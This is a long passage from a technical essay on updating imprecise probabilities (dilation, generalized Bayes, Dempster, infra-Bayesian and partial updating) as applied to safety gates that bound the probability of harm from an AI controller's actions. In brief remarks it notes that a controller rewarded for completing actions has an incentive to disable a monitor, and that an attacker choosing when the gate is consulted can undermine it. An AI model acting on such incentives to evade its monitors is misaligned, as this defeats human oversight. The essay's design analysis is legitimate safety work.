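The name comes from betting. Suppose an agent prices its bets with Dempster's rule. Before the report, it assigns probability 2/3 to A being sound, so it pays 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is sound. After the report, it assigns probability 1/2 to A being faulty, so it pays 0.45 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is faulty. The agent has paid 1.05 for two tickets that together return exactly 1 whether A is sound or faulty.

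Sure loss matters for a gate even though a gate doesn't bet, and the direction of the error matters most. With Dempster's rule, the gate refuses the action after either report, so it errs on the side of caution. With the geometric rule, the gate allows the action after either report, with a harm bound of zero, although A is faulty one time in three. Operators who rely on the geometric rule 300 times should expect about 100 accidents that the gate rated impossible.

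Gong and Meng trace both errors to incompatible assumptions about t. Dempster's rule effectively assumes t = 1 if the program reports B and t = 0 if it reports C, and the geometric rule assumes the reverse. The generalized Bayes rule also uses a different t for each end of its range, but the range after each report contains the right answer whatever t is. Assuming that the program picks at random (t = 1/2) gives 1/3 after either report and avoids both dilation and sure loss, but nothing in the description of the program supports that assumption.

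### No rule has every good property

A rule can also *contract* the range, so that the new range lies strictly inside the old one whatever the result. Gong and Meng find contraction as suspicious as dilation, because if every possible result would rule out the same probabilities, the observer could have ruled them out before seeing the result.

The generalized Bayes rule provably never contracts a range and never causes sure loss. In the model with the highest initial probability of harm, the probabilities after the various results average out to the initial one, so at least one of them must be as high or higher. The harm bound therefore stays the same or rises after at least one result. The drawback is that the generalized Bayes range always contains the ranges given by Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, so if either of those rules dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too.

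Gong and Meng prove that, for an observation with two possible results, if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, the other contracts it. The theorem applies to credal sets whose lower probabilities satisfy L(A or B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B), which include contamination neighbourhoods.

An invented election poll shows that the amount of missing data can determine whether Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates. The poll asks people for their vote and their party, and some people answer only one question or neither. If 20 per cent answer neither, the share for one candidate lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes the range to 0.17–0.83 under the generalized Bayes rule, 0.29–0.71 under Dempster's rule and 0.33–0.67 under the geometric rule. If only 4 per cent answer neither question, and the other answers rise in proportion,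 the initial range is 0.36–0.64. Learning the party then narrows the range to about 0.38–0.63 under Dempster's rule and widens it to 0.33–0.67 under the geometric rule.

In the earlier contamination neighbourhood example, the nominal probability of harm was 0.0001 and ε was 0.001, but ten irrelevant readings raised the gate's bound on that probability to 0.51.

| Rule | Breakers, after either report | Contamination set, after ten readings |
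|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1/3 exactly | 0.0001 to 0.0011 |
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 0.00005 to 0.51 |
| Dempster | 1/2 exactly | 0.00005 to 0.51 |
| Geometric | 0 exactly | 0.0001 exactly |

Dempster's rule doesn't help here because it treats the unrestricted weight ε as compatible with whatever happened, so all of that weight moves to the observed readings. The geometric rule counts only weight that was certain to produce the readings, so it discards all of ε and leaves only the nominal model, even after a single reading. An engineer who added ε to allow for unknown faults would probably not want a single status light reading to remove that allowance.

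### Failure to learn from a vacuous start

If the probability of harm ranges from 0 to 1 before the evidence, and the evidence has a positive lower probability, the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule both leave the range at 0 to 1. More data of the same kind don't narrow it. A model that gives harm a probability of 0 or 1 keeps that probability after any evidence to which it assigns a positive probability.

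*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) describes an investor who knows nothing about a new drug, so her set contains every possible cure rate. She then sees 75 cures in 100 patients. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability that the drug cures the next patient still ranges from 0 to 1, because the data eliminate only the rates of exactly 0 and exactly 1 and leave rates arbitrarily close to both. *Maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the models that assigned the evidence the highest probability, produces 0.75, but it would produce the same figure after three cures in four patients. Neither rule gives a sensible result, and a designer who starts a gate from a vacuous bound has to either use a rule that can reject models or supply more information at the start.

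Dempster's rule can narrow a vacuous range of probabilities, but the narrowing may come from the rule's assumptions instead of the evidence. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer fights a wrestler, nobody knows anything about their chances, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the results "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance anywhere between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule puts it at exactly 1/2 and would do the same if the witness reported a mismatch, so the range contracts with either report.

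The 2017 version of *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* argues that the right answer depends on what the witness meant. If he happened to see both results and they matched, he has told us nothing about who is stronger. If he knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2. Engineers face the same ambiguity when a log records that a warning light matched the state of a valve, because the match could be a one-time coincidence or a result of the wiring. They need to write down in advance what the monitor could have reported and why, which the statistician Glenn Shafer called the *protocol*. If the match results from the wiring, the engineers should change the models themselves and not just condition them.

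### Dropping models that predicted badly

Power-grid models A, B and C from the first section gave the load readings probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their probabilities of harm were 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.2. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only model A, so the harm bound falls from 0.2 to 0.0001. If model C is true, the new bound is too low by a factor of 2,000.

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise. The decision maker chooses a threshold ρ between 0 and 1, keeps each model P that satisfies

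P(e) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any model gave e)

and conditions the models that are left. With ρ = 0 this is the generalized Bayes rule, and with ρ = 1 it is maximum-likelihood updating. The threshold may differ from one kind of evidence to another, so engineers could set it low for an unreliable sensor.

In the grid example, model C gave the readings about 1.1 per cent of the probability that model A did, so any ρ above 0.011 removes C from the list of three models and lowers the bound to 0.001 or less. However, Kovach's rule applies to a convex set, which also contains mixtures of the models. Mixtures never affect the bound under the generalized Bayes rule, but they can under Kovach's. With ρ = 0.05, for example, a mixture with 96 per cent of its weight on C and 4 per cent on A gives the readings a probability of 0.045, which is just enough to stay in the set. After conditioning,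 this mixture gives harm a probability of 0.043, so a gate at 0.01 blocks the action. With mixtures in the set, the action passes only when ρ is at least about 0.185.

Kovach's own example has the same feature. An observer has three models of an urn with red, blue and yellow balls and learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. The probability of this news was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under the three models, and the updated probability of blue is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. With ρ = 0.5, the last model fails because 0.4 is below 0.45, which is half the highest probability. If only the three models count, the upper probability of blue falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If mixtures also count, it falls only to 0.70, because a mixture close to the rejected model survives. The designer of a gate should therefore decide whether mixtures count as models before choosing ρ, since the same ρ can make the test lenient or severe.

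Dropping models that predicted badly lowers the harm bound only if those are the alarming models. In the breaker example, the most alarming model after the program reports B is the one with t = 1, which also gave that report the highest probability, so no value of ρ brings the bound below 1/2. Raising ρ only raises the lower end of the range, to 1/6 at ρ = 0.6 and 1/3 at ρ = 0.75. Beyond 0.75, the lower end exceeds 1/3 after either report, which is sure loss.

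Partial updating works worse on contamination sets, because the members tailored to the data predict it best. After the 20 irrelevant readings in the earlier example, partial updating with ρ = 0.01 would discard the nominal model, keep the tailored members and leave the harm bound at 0.999.

A likelihood test can discard the true model. If model C is true, the share-price argument from the previous section shows that the chance of the readings ever favouring one particular rival by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 20. With two rivals, the limit doubles to 1 in 10. With hundreds, the argument gives no protection at ρ = 0.05, because some model will often fit the noise much better than the true model does.

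Repeated testing can also make the result depend on the order of the readings. Suppose that a first reading favours model X over model Y by 30 to 1, and a second favours Y over X by 30 to 1. Together, they favour neither. If an engineer has only these two models and applies the test with ρ = 0.05 after each reading, she drops Y after the first, and the second can't restore it. If the readings had come in the other order, she would have dropped X. Kovach proves that the generalized Bayes rule is the only version of partial updating that is guaranteed to avoid this dependence on order. The engineer can also avoid it by storing every model and repeating the test on the whole record each time, as the α-set does with its weights. This takes more memory and computing, but for a safety gate it seems clearly better than letting an early fluke remove a model permanently.

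### Letting the stakes set the size of the set

Hill argues that the generalized Bayes rule and maximum-likelihood updating are extremes of a single method, and that the right point between them depends on how important the decision is. His decision maker has a nested series of credal sets, which he calls a *confidence ranking*. The smallest set represents everything she believes, including beliefs she barely trusts, while the largest represents only what she is most sure of. She uses larger sets for more important decisions.

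Each confidence level has its own threshold for the probability that a model must assign to the evidence, and the threshold is lower at higher confidence levels. When evidence arrives, the agent removes from each set the models that fall below that set's threshold and conditions the rest on the evidence. If no models in a set remain, the agent drops that level and uses the next larger set.

Suppose the engineers' sets of grid models are {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, with thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, the values Hill uses in an example about an investor. After the load readings, every model passes the threshold for each set that contains it. The harm bound is 0.0001 for a trivial decision, 0.001 for a moderately important one and 0.2 for a grave one.

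Suppose instead that the readings were surprising, with probability 0.02 under A and 0.3 under B. Model A is the only model at the lowest level and it fails there, so even trivial decisions now use {A, B}, and their harm bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. An ordinary Bayesian with only model A would have kept using it. Widening the set after a surprise seems to be the best feature of Hill's rule for a gate, because a model that has just failed badly is a poor basis for approving anything.

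The rule is less useful against dilation because its tighter bounds apply mainly to low-stakes actions. Blocking a possible blackout is a high-stakes decision, so the gate should use the largest set and the lowest threshold, which is close to the generalized Bayes rule. Fixed thresholds also fail on long logs, since any particular sequence of a thousand readings is extremely improbable under every model. Hill notes that thresholds on likelihood ratios seem more reasonable when the decision maker must compare different kinds of evidence.

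### Discounting models instead of dropping them

The first version of ARIA's Safeguarded AI thesis cited another approach, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, which gives each model in the set a weight between 0 and 1, with the best-supported model at 1. After new evidence, each weight is multiplied by the probability that its model gave the evidence, and all the weights are then rescaled so that the largest is 1. If the grid models start with equal weights, the load readings leave A with 1, B with 0.1 and C with about 0.011. The ratios between the weights are the same as a Bayesian's, but this approach doesn't use the weights to average over the models.

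Halpern and Leung use the weights to choose actions by *minimax weighted expected regret*. Regret is how much worse an action's result is than the best available result. For each action, the decision maker calculates the expected regret under every model, multiplies it by the model's weight and notes the largest product. She then takes the action whose largest product is smallest.

Suppose a blackout is a loss of 100 and postponing the maintenance is a loss of 1. If the engineers go ahead and a blackout follows, their regret is 99, the difference between the two losses. This has probability 0.2 under model C, so the expected regret of going ahead is 19.8, which the model's weight of 0.011 reduces to 0.22. Postponing has an expected regret of almost 1 under model A, which has full weight. The engineers therefore go ahead. Without the weights, they would have compared 19.8 with 1 and postponed.

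The weights fall gradually as evidence accumulates, so a small change in a reading doesn't suddenly remove a model. The order of the evidence doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But the weighted figure is not a harm bound. C's weight times its probability of harm is about 0.0022, and if C is true, the probability of harm is still 0.2. A designer therefore can't use 0.0022 as the probability of harm in a gate that refuses actions above a stated probability. The method is better suited to a controller that has to choose among several actions, and someone has to specify the losses for those actions.

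### Counting the result that did not happen

In the two-coin case, let p be the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is worth exactly 1/2 at first. Once the first toss is known, whichever way it lands, the probability of winning can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule values an option at its lowest expected value across the set, so the bet is now worth nothing.

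Suppose someone then offers 0.4 for the bet. Before the first toss, keeping the bet whatever happens has a worst-case value of 0.5, so the holder prefers that plan to selling. After the first toss, whichever way it lands, she prefers to sell. Her choices violate *dynamic consistency*, which requires that a plan judged best before the evidence is still judged best after it. The gate in the monitor example also violates this requirement, since it approves the action before the monitor reports and blocks it after either reading.

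Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian update fixes this by keeping a record of the result that did not occur. For each model, it stores the probabilities on the observed branch without rescaling them to sum to 1. It also stores a constant, which is the expected value of the agent's plan on all the other branches. In the coin example, after the first toss lands heads, the model with a given p has probability p of a second head. Its constant is 1/2 − p, which is the probability that the first toss would have landed tails and the same bet would have won. The worst case across the set is

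inf over p of [ p + (1/2 − p) ] = 1/2

The two terms in p cancel, so the value of the plan stays at 1/2. In general, the update ranks the options on the observed branch in the same order as the agent would have ranked complete plans that differ only on that branch, so it is dynamically consistent by construction.

To keep the results on a scale from 0 to 1, Kosoy and Appel then shift and stretch them. Write W(f, g) for the lowest expected value across the set when the agent gets f on the observed branch and g on the others. The rescaled value is

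[ W(f, g) − W(0, g) ] / [ W(1, g) − W(0, g) ]

With the bet on both branches, W(f, g) is 1/2, W(0, g) is 0 and W(1, g) is 1/2, so the bet scores 1, the same as a guaranteed win on the observed branch. This is correct for ranking plans. If the agent swapped the bet for a guaranteed win after heads, the plan would still be worth only 1/2, because in the worst case, p = 1/2, she always loses after tails. But anyone who read the score as a probability would conclude that the second toss was certain to land heads, when it might be certain to land tails.

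The formula also explains why the two older rules go wrong. Let the value be 1 if the action is safe and 0 if it causes harm. The formula reduces to the geometric rule if g is 0 everywhere, which means that harm was certain on every other branch, and to Dempster's rule if g is 1 everywhere, which means that safety was certain there. Neither assumption fits the breakers, because a controller that would have used breaker A after either report faced neither certain harm nor certain safety on the other branch.

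Kosoy and Appel also allow a weighted list of credal sets. Evidence changes the weights much as in ordinary Bayesian updating, so an agent can learn which set to trust even if it never ranks the models inside a set. This benefit again depends on g. If the other branches are valued at 0, each set's weight is multiplied by the lower probability it gave the evidence. That probability is zero for a set containing every distribution, so the hypothesis "anything might happen" loses all its weight after the first reading, even if it is the only true hypothesis on the list.

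### What a guarantee for the whole plan covers

For the monitor, the infra-Bayesian calculation adds the probabilities of harm on both branches. If h is the probability that harm and an alarm occur together, the probability that harm and silence occur together is 0.01 − h. The plan to act whatever the monitor reports therefore has a total harm probability of 0.01 in every model, so it passes a gate at 0.015 both before and after the monitor reports.

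Suppose the system refuses to act after an alarm and acts only after silence. This halves the number of actions, but the worst-case total harm is still 0.01, because all the harm might follow silence.

The drawback is that 0.01 no longer bounds the probability of harm from the action that the gate is about to approve. After an alarm, the true probability of harm could be 0.02 without violating the guarantee, because the probability after silence would then be 0. An operator who counts blackouts over a year may be right to limit the total. But a patient whose monitor has just sounded would reasonably ask about her own risk, and only the generalized Bayes rule gives a bound on that risk that holds under every model in the set.

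The guarantee also requires the system to carry out the whole plan. Suppose the controller starts to skip the action whenever the monitor is silent. The total probability of harm stays at 0.01 or less per opportunity to act, but the controller acts on only half of its opportunities, so up to 2 per cent of its actions could cause harm. A gate that checks plans therefore needs a record of what the system would have done after every other reading, and somebody has to verify that record. If an attacker can choose when the system consults the gate, the average across branches may be meaningless.

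Economists have studied this trade-off as one between dynamic consistency and *consequentialism*, the requirement that choices after the evidence depend only on what can still happen. Kovach notes that decision makers who judge options by their worst case find it hard to satisfy both, unless their credal sets are built to match the order in which evidence arrives. The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism. The generalized Bayes rule, partial updating and Hill's confidence rule all keep it, but they can reverse a plan made before the evidence arrived.

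Hill adds that the case for dynamic consistency is strongest when the decision maker knows in advance everything she might learn. A gate that receives one of two readings from a monitor nearly meets this condition, and its designers can write out the whole plan. If the gate instead receives an open-ended stream of logs and messages, they can't list every branch of the plan, so they can't calculate the constant that the infra-Bayesian update needs. A surprising message may also show that the plan was based on a mistake, and then it would be wrong to stick to it.

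## Deciding whether to observe and whether to keep the earlier bound

Engineers sometimes know in advance that a reading will widen a harm bound, whatever its value. They can take the reading and accept the wider bound, refuse the reading, or take it but keep the old bound. Refusing seems to break the maxim that people should collect free evidence. Keeping the old bound seems to break a different maxim, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, warn against confusing the two maxims. They think the statistician I. J. Good did so when he interpreted his own theorem about free evidence.

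### Good's theorem

Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for a Bayesian with precise probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had found versions of the result earlier. Suppose someone must choose an act a and can first learn which of several results b has occurred. Write E(a | b) for the expected value of the act after result b. The value of choosing without the evidence is

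max over a of [ sum over b of P(b) × E(a | b) ]

and the value of choosing with it is

sum over b of P(b) × [ max over a of E(a | b) ]

The second figure is at least as large as the first, because someone who learns the result can still choose the same act every time. It is larger if no single act is best after every result.

Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on the marble wins 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Someone who doesn't know which urn it is takes the bet, which is worth 1 on average. Someone who learns which urn it is bets only if it is the black one, and averages 1.5. If one urn instead holds eight black marbles and two white, and the other the reverse, learning which urn it is raises the average only from 1 to 1.1.

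The theorem concerns the average over possible results, taken before the evidence arrives, so a particular result can still be bad news. It also assumes that the person knows she will update by conditioning and then maximize expected value. The evidence must be free, and getting it must not change the value of her options. Hearing the end of a novel costs no money but changes the value of reading it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

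### Refusing a test for a fatal disease

Seidenfeld and Wasserman illustrate dilation with a medical example. A physician tells a patient that she has a 1/2 probability of having a fatal disease, and that he will do a blood test tomorrow. Whatever the test shows, the probability will then range from 0 to 1. They ask whether she should allow the test, and whether it could be rational to pay to prevent it.

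The answer depends on what she can do about the disease. Suppose an operation cures it, but only 40 per cent of patients survive the operation, whether or not they were ill. Without the operation, she dies if she is ill and lives if she isn't. The two test results are equally likely. She cares only about surviving and chooses by the worst-case rule.

If she refuses the test, her chance of survival is 50 per cent without the operation and 40 per cent with it, so she declines the operation. If she has the test, after either result her chance without the operation could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The worst case is 0, so she chooses the operation, which gives her a 40 per cent chance. She can work this out today, so she refuses the test, and would accept any loss of less than ten percentage points in her chance of survival to avoid it.

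A precise Bayesian would never do this, whichever member of the credal set she believed:

| Probability of disease after a positive result | After a negative result | Survival without the test | With the test, for a Bayesian who believes this model | With the test, for the worst-case chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
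| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Under every one of these models, the test lowers a worst-case chooser's score by ten points, even though anyone who believed just one of the models would find the test useful or, at worst, irrelevant.

Good's proof fails here because the worst-case rule introduces a minimum. Choosing after seeing the evidence helps in the proof because an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Taking minima has the opposite effect, since an average of minima is no larger than the minimum of the averages. Before the test, declining the operation has an expected value of 50 in every model, so its minimum is 50. After each result its minimum is 0, so the average of those minima is also 0.

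Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, give an example in which the evidence is only a fair coin toss. An agent must either pay 50 cents or take a bet that wins or loses a dollar on an event with probability exactly 1/2. Before the toss, the bet is better because its expected value is zero. After the toss, whichever way it lands, the event's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet's worst-case expected value is then a loss of 80 cents, so an agent that chooses by the worst case pays the 50 cents.

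A gate with a fixed threshold behaves similarly. In the monitor example, either reading pushes the bound past the threshold, so installing the monitor stops an action whose risk its owners had accepted. A controller rewarded for completing actions then has a reason to disable the monitor.

### Ignoring the result as a policy

The patient would lose nothing by having the test if she could then ignore the result. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern showed in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) that a worst-case chooser can do best by ignoring information, even when it is relevant. The reasoning is short when the event's probability is known and the credal set allows every possible link between the event and the observation.

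Declining the operation whatever the test shows gives the patient a 50 per cent chance of survival under every model. In one of the models, the test result is independent of the disease, so no way of using the result can raise her chance above 50 per cent. Every policy therefore has a worst case of 50 per cent or less, and always declining reaches that limit. Operating only after a positive result gives her a chance of between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the model.

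This result is about policies the patient chooses before the test. It doesn't imply that the probability of disease is still 1/2 after a positive test. If she reconsiders when the test result arrives and applies the worst-case rule, she will choose the operation, so she gains nothing unless she can commit to the plan (the problem of dynamic consistency from the previous section). Refusing the test is a substitute for that commitment, but a poor one if somebody might later find out what the test means.

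Grünwald and Halpern also gave a Bayesian argument that using information can make predictions worse when data are scarce. Suppose engineers start with a uniform prior over the rate of harm after an alarm, then observe ten alarms and no harm. Their estimate for the next alarm is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the monitor is irrelevant, the overall rate of 0.01 would have been much more accurate. Pedersen and Wheeler object that using expected benefit to decide whether to update requires probabilities over probabilities, which are hard to interpret. Their objection doesn't affect the worst-case argument, which compares the policies model by model.

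### Whether the decision rule or the set is at fault

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed paying to remain ignorant in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Bradley and Steele cite their work and Grünwald and Halpern's for the finding that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence, and attribute the examples to dilation. They present the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise beliefs are not irrational, and that every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes endorses paying to avoid free evidence.

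Seidenfeld responds by giving up the worst-case rule and keeping the credal set. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, he treats the refusal of free information as a reason to reject the rule, not as an objection to dilation. Bradley and Steele also blame the rule, and prefer one that may permit refusing free evidence but never requires it.

This reply seems right about the patient. The range of 0 to 1 means only that the models disagree about what the test shows. She loses the ten points because she also treats each option as if its least favourable model were true. The reply is more of a problem for a gate, because a fixed threshold on the upper probability is itself a kind of worst-case rule. If Seidenfeld is right, a designer whose monitor causes dilation should reconsider the gate rather than the world models.

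His co-author was less tolerant. Wasserman and Seidenfeld state two conditions on which gambles a person accepts, which translate roughly into requirements on a gate:

- If the gate would approve an action after every possible reading, it should approve the action now.
- If the gate would refuse an action after every possible reading, it should refuse the action now.

With finitely many possible readings, the generalized Bayes rule always meets the first requirement, because in each model the current probability of harm is an average of the probabilities after the possible readings. Dilation can violate the second requirement. The paper notes that many people, including Wasserman, find violations of these requirements unacceptable. Walley called violations of the first incoherent but did not object to violations of the second, which the paper seems to present as surprising.

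A designer could enforce the second requirement by making the gate refuse beforehand as well. But then the availability of a monitor that nobody understands would block the action, even if nobody switched it on. It may be better to accept the inconsistency and prevent the controller from choosing whether the gate decides before or after seeing the reading.

Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that Good's principle is a general requirement of rationality, since it rests on strong assumptions about a person's future beliefs and choices. They also point out that it can fail for someone with precise probabilities, if she doesn't require the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases to sum to the probability that one of them occurs. In one example, a fair coin decides how to pick a whole number. After heads, the number n has probability 1/2^n. After tails, every number is equally likely, which means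 that each has probability zero. Heads has probability 1/2 at first but becomes certain once she sees the number, whichever it is, so if she had bet on tails she would pay not to see it. A gate that receives finitely many readings won't meet this problem, so the example is a stronger argument against the principle than in defense of the worst-case rule.

Imprecise reasoners do respect evidence in one sense. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) proves that, under a regularity condition, a credal set defers to the set that results from updating it on whichever result is true. A gate has a similar property. If the designer learns only that the reading was one that would lead the gate to approve, the harm bound given that fact is also within the threshold. So an approval from the better-informed gate is worth trusting, but this doesn't make a monitor worth installing if it leads only to refusals.

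### White's coin and Joyce's reply

The philosopher Roger White thinks imprecise probabilities themselves are at fault. His 2010 argument concerns what people should believe and doesn't depend on a decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a version with two coins, one fair and the other with an unknown bias. Somebody tosses them separately, looks at both, and truthfully announces either "match" or "split".

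Before the announcement, the observer gives the fair coin probability 1/2 of heads and the mystery coin a range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. After "match", she knows that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the mystery coin did, so she must give both the same probability of heads. If both are now at 1/2, she has gained a precise opinion about the mystery coin without learning anything about its bias. If both have the wide range, she has lost a well-founded opinion about the fair coin. The same happens after "split". White thinks it absurd for an announcement linking the fair coin to something she knows nothing about to change her view of the fair coin, and he takes this as a decisive objection to imprecise credences.

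James Joyce, who defends them, replied in 2011 that the announcement is highly relevant to the fair coin. If b is the mystery coin's probability of heads, the fair coin's probability of heads is b after "match" and 1 − b after "split". Suppose b is 0.9. In 1,000 rounds, the coins match about 500 times, and the fair coin lands heads in about 450 of those. Someone who insists on 1/2 after every announcement will be badly wrong about these rounds. The announcement is irrelevant only if b is exactly 1/2, and we have no evidence that it is.

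White can answer that the observer has no reason to move up from 1/2 rather than down. That's true, but it doesn't give the observer a reason to stay at exactly 1/2. For that, White needs something like the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The failure-rate example in the first section showed that the principle's results depend heavily on the choice of scale. I find Joyce's answer more convincing, especially for a harm bound, where an error in one direction can injure somebody.

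### Two senses of irrelevance

Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right, and that the puzzle depends on an ambiguity about independence. The two tosses are independent, but the announcement and the fair toss are not. Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish two properties that are equivalent for a single probability distribution but can differ for a set of distributions. Two events are *completely stochastically independent* if they are independent under every member of the set. One event is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning whether it happened leaves the other's lower and upper probabilities unchanged. Irrelevance can hold in only one direction, and it can hold even if the events are dependent under some members of the set.

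They argue that White wrongly treats irrelevance as symmetric and as implying independence, and that Joyce wrongly concludes that the mathematics forces the fair coin's probability to dilate. In their model, the announcement depends on the fair toss but is irrelevant to the observer's estimate of it, so she keeps 1/2.

Pedersen and Wheeler's diagnosis is useful, but a gate that calculates all its bounds from one credal set can't use their alternative. Suppose every member of the set gives "match" a probability of 1/2 and gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads after either announcement. Then each of the four combinations of heads and tails has probability 1/4, and the mystery coin must be fair. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this result by constructing the joint distributions in one way for questions about the fair coin and in another for questions about the announcement.

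They also defend keeping 1/2 with a betting test that they credit to Clark Glymour. The observer guesses how the fair coin landed and wins or loses one euro, but only in rounds where the coins match. If she always guesses heads, an opponent who knows this can choose a mystery coin with b = 0.3, and she loses 20 cents a round on average. If she tosses another fair coin to decide each guess, her average loss is zero whatever the mystery coin's bias.

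That makes random guessing safe, but it doesn't make 1/2 the right probability. Random guessing works because a wrong guess of heads is as bad as a wrong guess of tails, whereas an operator choosing between a blackout and an hour's delay faces mistakes that aren't equally bad. The test gives the same result for Walley's two coins, where nobody knows how the second toss depends on the first. Pedersen and Wheeler accept that random guessing breaks even there too, but they say that there is no evidence for treating the first toss as irrelevant and that dilation is reasonable. So passing the test can't justify keeping the old figure.

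Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argued in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015) that White's story was bound to seem odd because the observer learns an "if and only if" statement, and such statements have surprising effects on precise probabilities too. If she is sure that b is 0.9, learning "match" moves her probability for the fair coin from 1/2 to 0.9, although nobody has told her how either coin landed. Once she sees why, the change looks sensible. Similarly, if she has no idea what b is, it seems natural for her to have no firm view of a coin when she knows only that it matched the other.

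This greatly weakens White's intuition, but may not defeat it entirely. With a precise b of 0.9, "split" moves the fair coin's probability to 0.1 and the other announcement moves it to 0.9, which average to 1/2. Under dilation, the range widens in the same way after either announcement, which happens in no precise example. Defenders of dilation still have to explain this widening by the disagreement between models that was there from the start.

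### Writing irrelevance into the model

Engineers who know that a reading is unrelated to harm should include that in the credal set, so that observing the reading doesn't change the bound. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *improper* if it occurs only because the model omits something people know about how the events are related, and *proper* if the model accurately records what they know.

The engineers also have to decide how strong an irrelevance assumption to make. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a fat coin that lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer calls the colour that landed, but if the coin lands on its edge, he calls black or white for unknown reasons. The coin is tossed twice, and the probability that he calls black on either toss is between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever he called on the other. Each call is therefore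 irrelevant to the other, but the calls may not be independent, since he could be copying his earlier call when the coin lands on its edge.

Whether the calls are independent in every model or merely irrelevant to each other affects a bound on the pair, but not a bound on one call. For example, the colours could stand for the positions of two valves, with harm occurring if both are in the same position. The probability of harm is then at most 0.58 if the calls are independent in every model, but it can reach 0.70 if each is merely irrelevant to the other. A specification that covers combinations of events therefore needs either to assume independence in every model or to set a higher bound.

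Exact independence is a lot to claim about real equipment, but a gate can often make do with less. Suppose the engineers can show that harm is at most r times as likely after one of the monitor's readings as after the other. With an overall probability of harm of 0.01 and two equally likely readings, the bound after either one is 0.02 × r/(1 + r):

| Largest ratio, r | Harm bound after either reading |
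|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.018 |
| No limit | 0.020 |

A gate at 0.015 stays open if r is 3 or less. Instruments with more possible readings need a tighter limit, but a limit of 1.5 is enough for any number of readings. In each model, the probability of harm given the least alarming reading can't be above the average of 0.01, so the probability given the most alarming one can't exceed 0.015. Engineers may find such a limit much easier to defend than a claim that the monitor is completely uninformative.

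### Keeping the old bound without that knowledge

If nobody can limit the link between the reading and harm, the wide interval correctly reports what the models leave open. Henry Kyburg would still have kept the old figure. In his theory of evidential probability, he uses the most precise applicable statistic that the others don't contradict. The patient with a positive test is one of all patients, half of whom have the disease, and also one of those who test positive, for whom the range is 0 to 1. The wide range doesn't contradict 1/2, so Kyburg uses 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this policy rules out dilation but conflicts with conditioning, an objection Isaac Levi pressed in the 1970s. For Levi, the figure for all patients applies to this one only if the extra information about her is irrelevant, and not knowing how it matters doesn't make it irrelevant.

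Both positions cause problems for a safety gate. Suppose a warning light always precedes harm, but nobody has kept records of it. Under Kyburg's policy, the bound stays at the overall rate when the light comes on, and the gate approves the action. Levi's policy has trouble with details such as an action's timestamp, because nobody has accident statistics for that exact second. If engineers put no limit on how the timestamp might relate to harm, conditioning on it makes the bound vacuous, so Levi's side must constantly judge which details are irrelevant. The two sides disagree about whether a lack of information can replace such a judgement, and it's hard to see why it should for a safety gate. Engineers can write "the timestamp changes the odds of harm very little" into the model, where a reviewer can challenge it.

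Whether further work will help depends on where the range came from. Wasserman and Seidenfeld borrow a distinction from Levi between *imprecise* probabilities, which are an unfinished description of a precise opinion, and *indeterminate* ones, which are a complete description of an opinion that has no single value. More careful questioning can narrow only an imprecise range, and so remove the dilation. If a range is wide because nobody has asked the manufacturer how the monitor works, it is worth asking. If the manufacturer doesn't know either, only new data about the monitor and the harm together will help.

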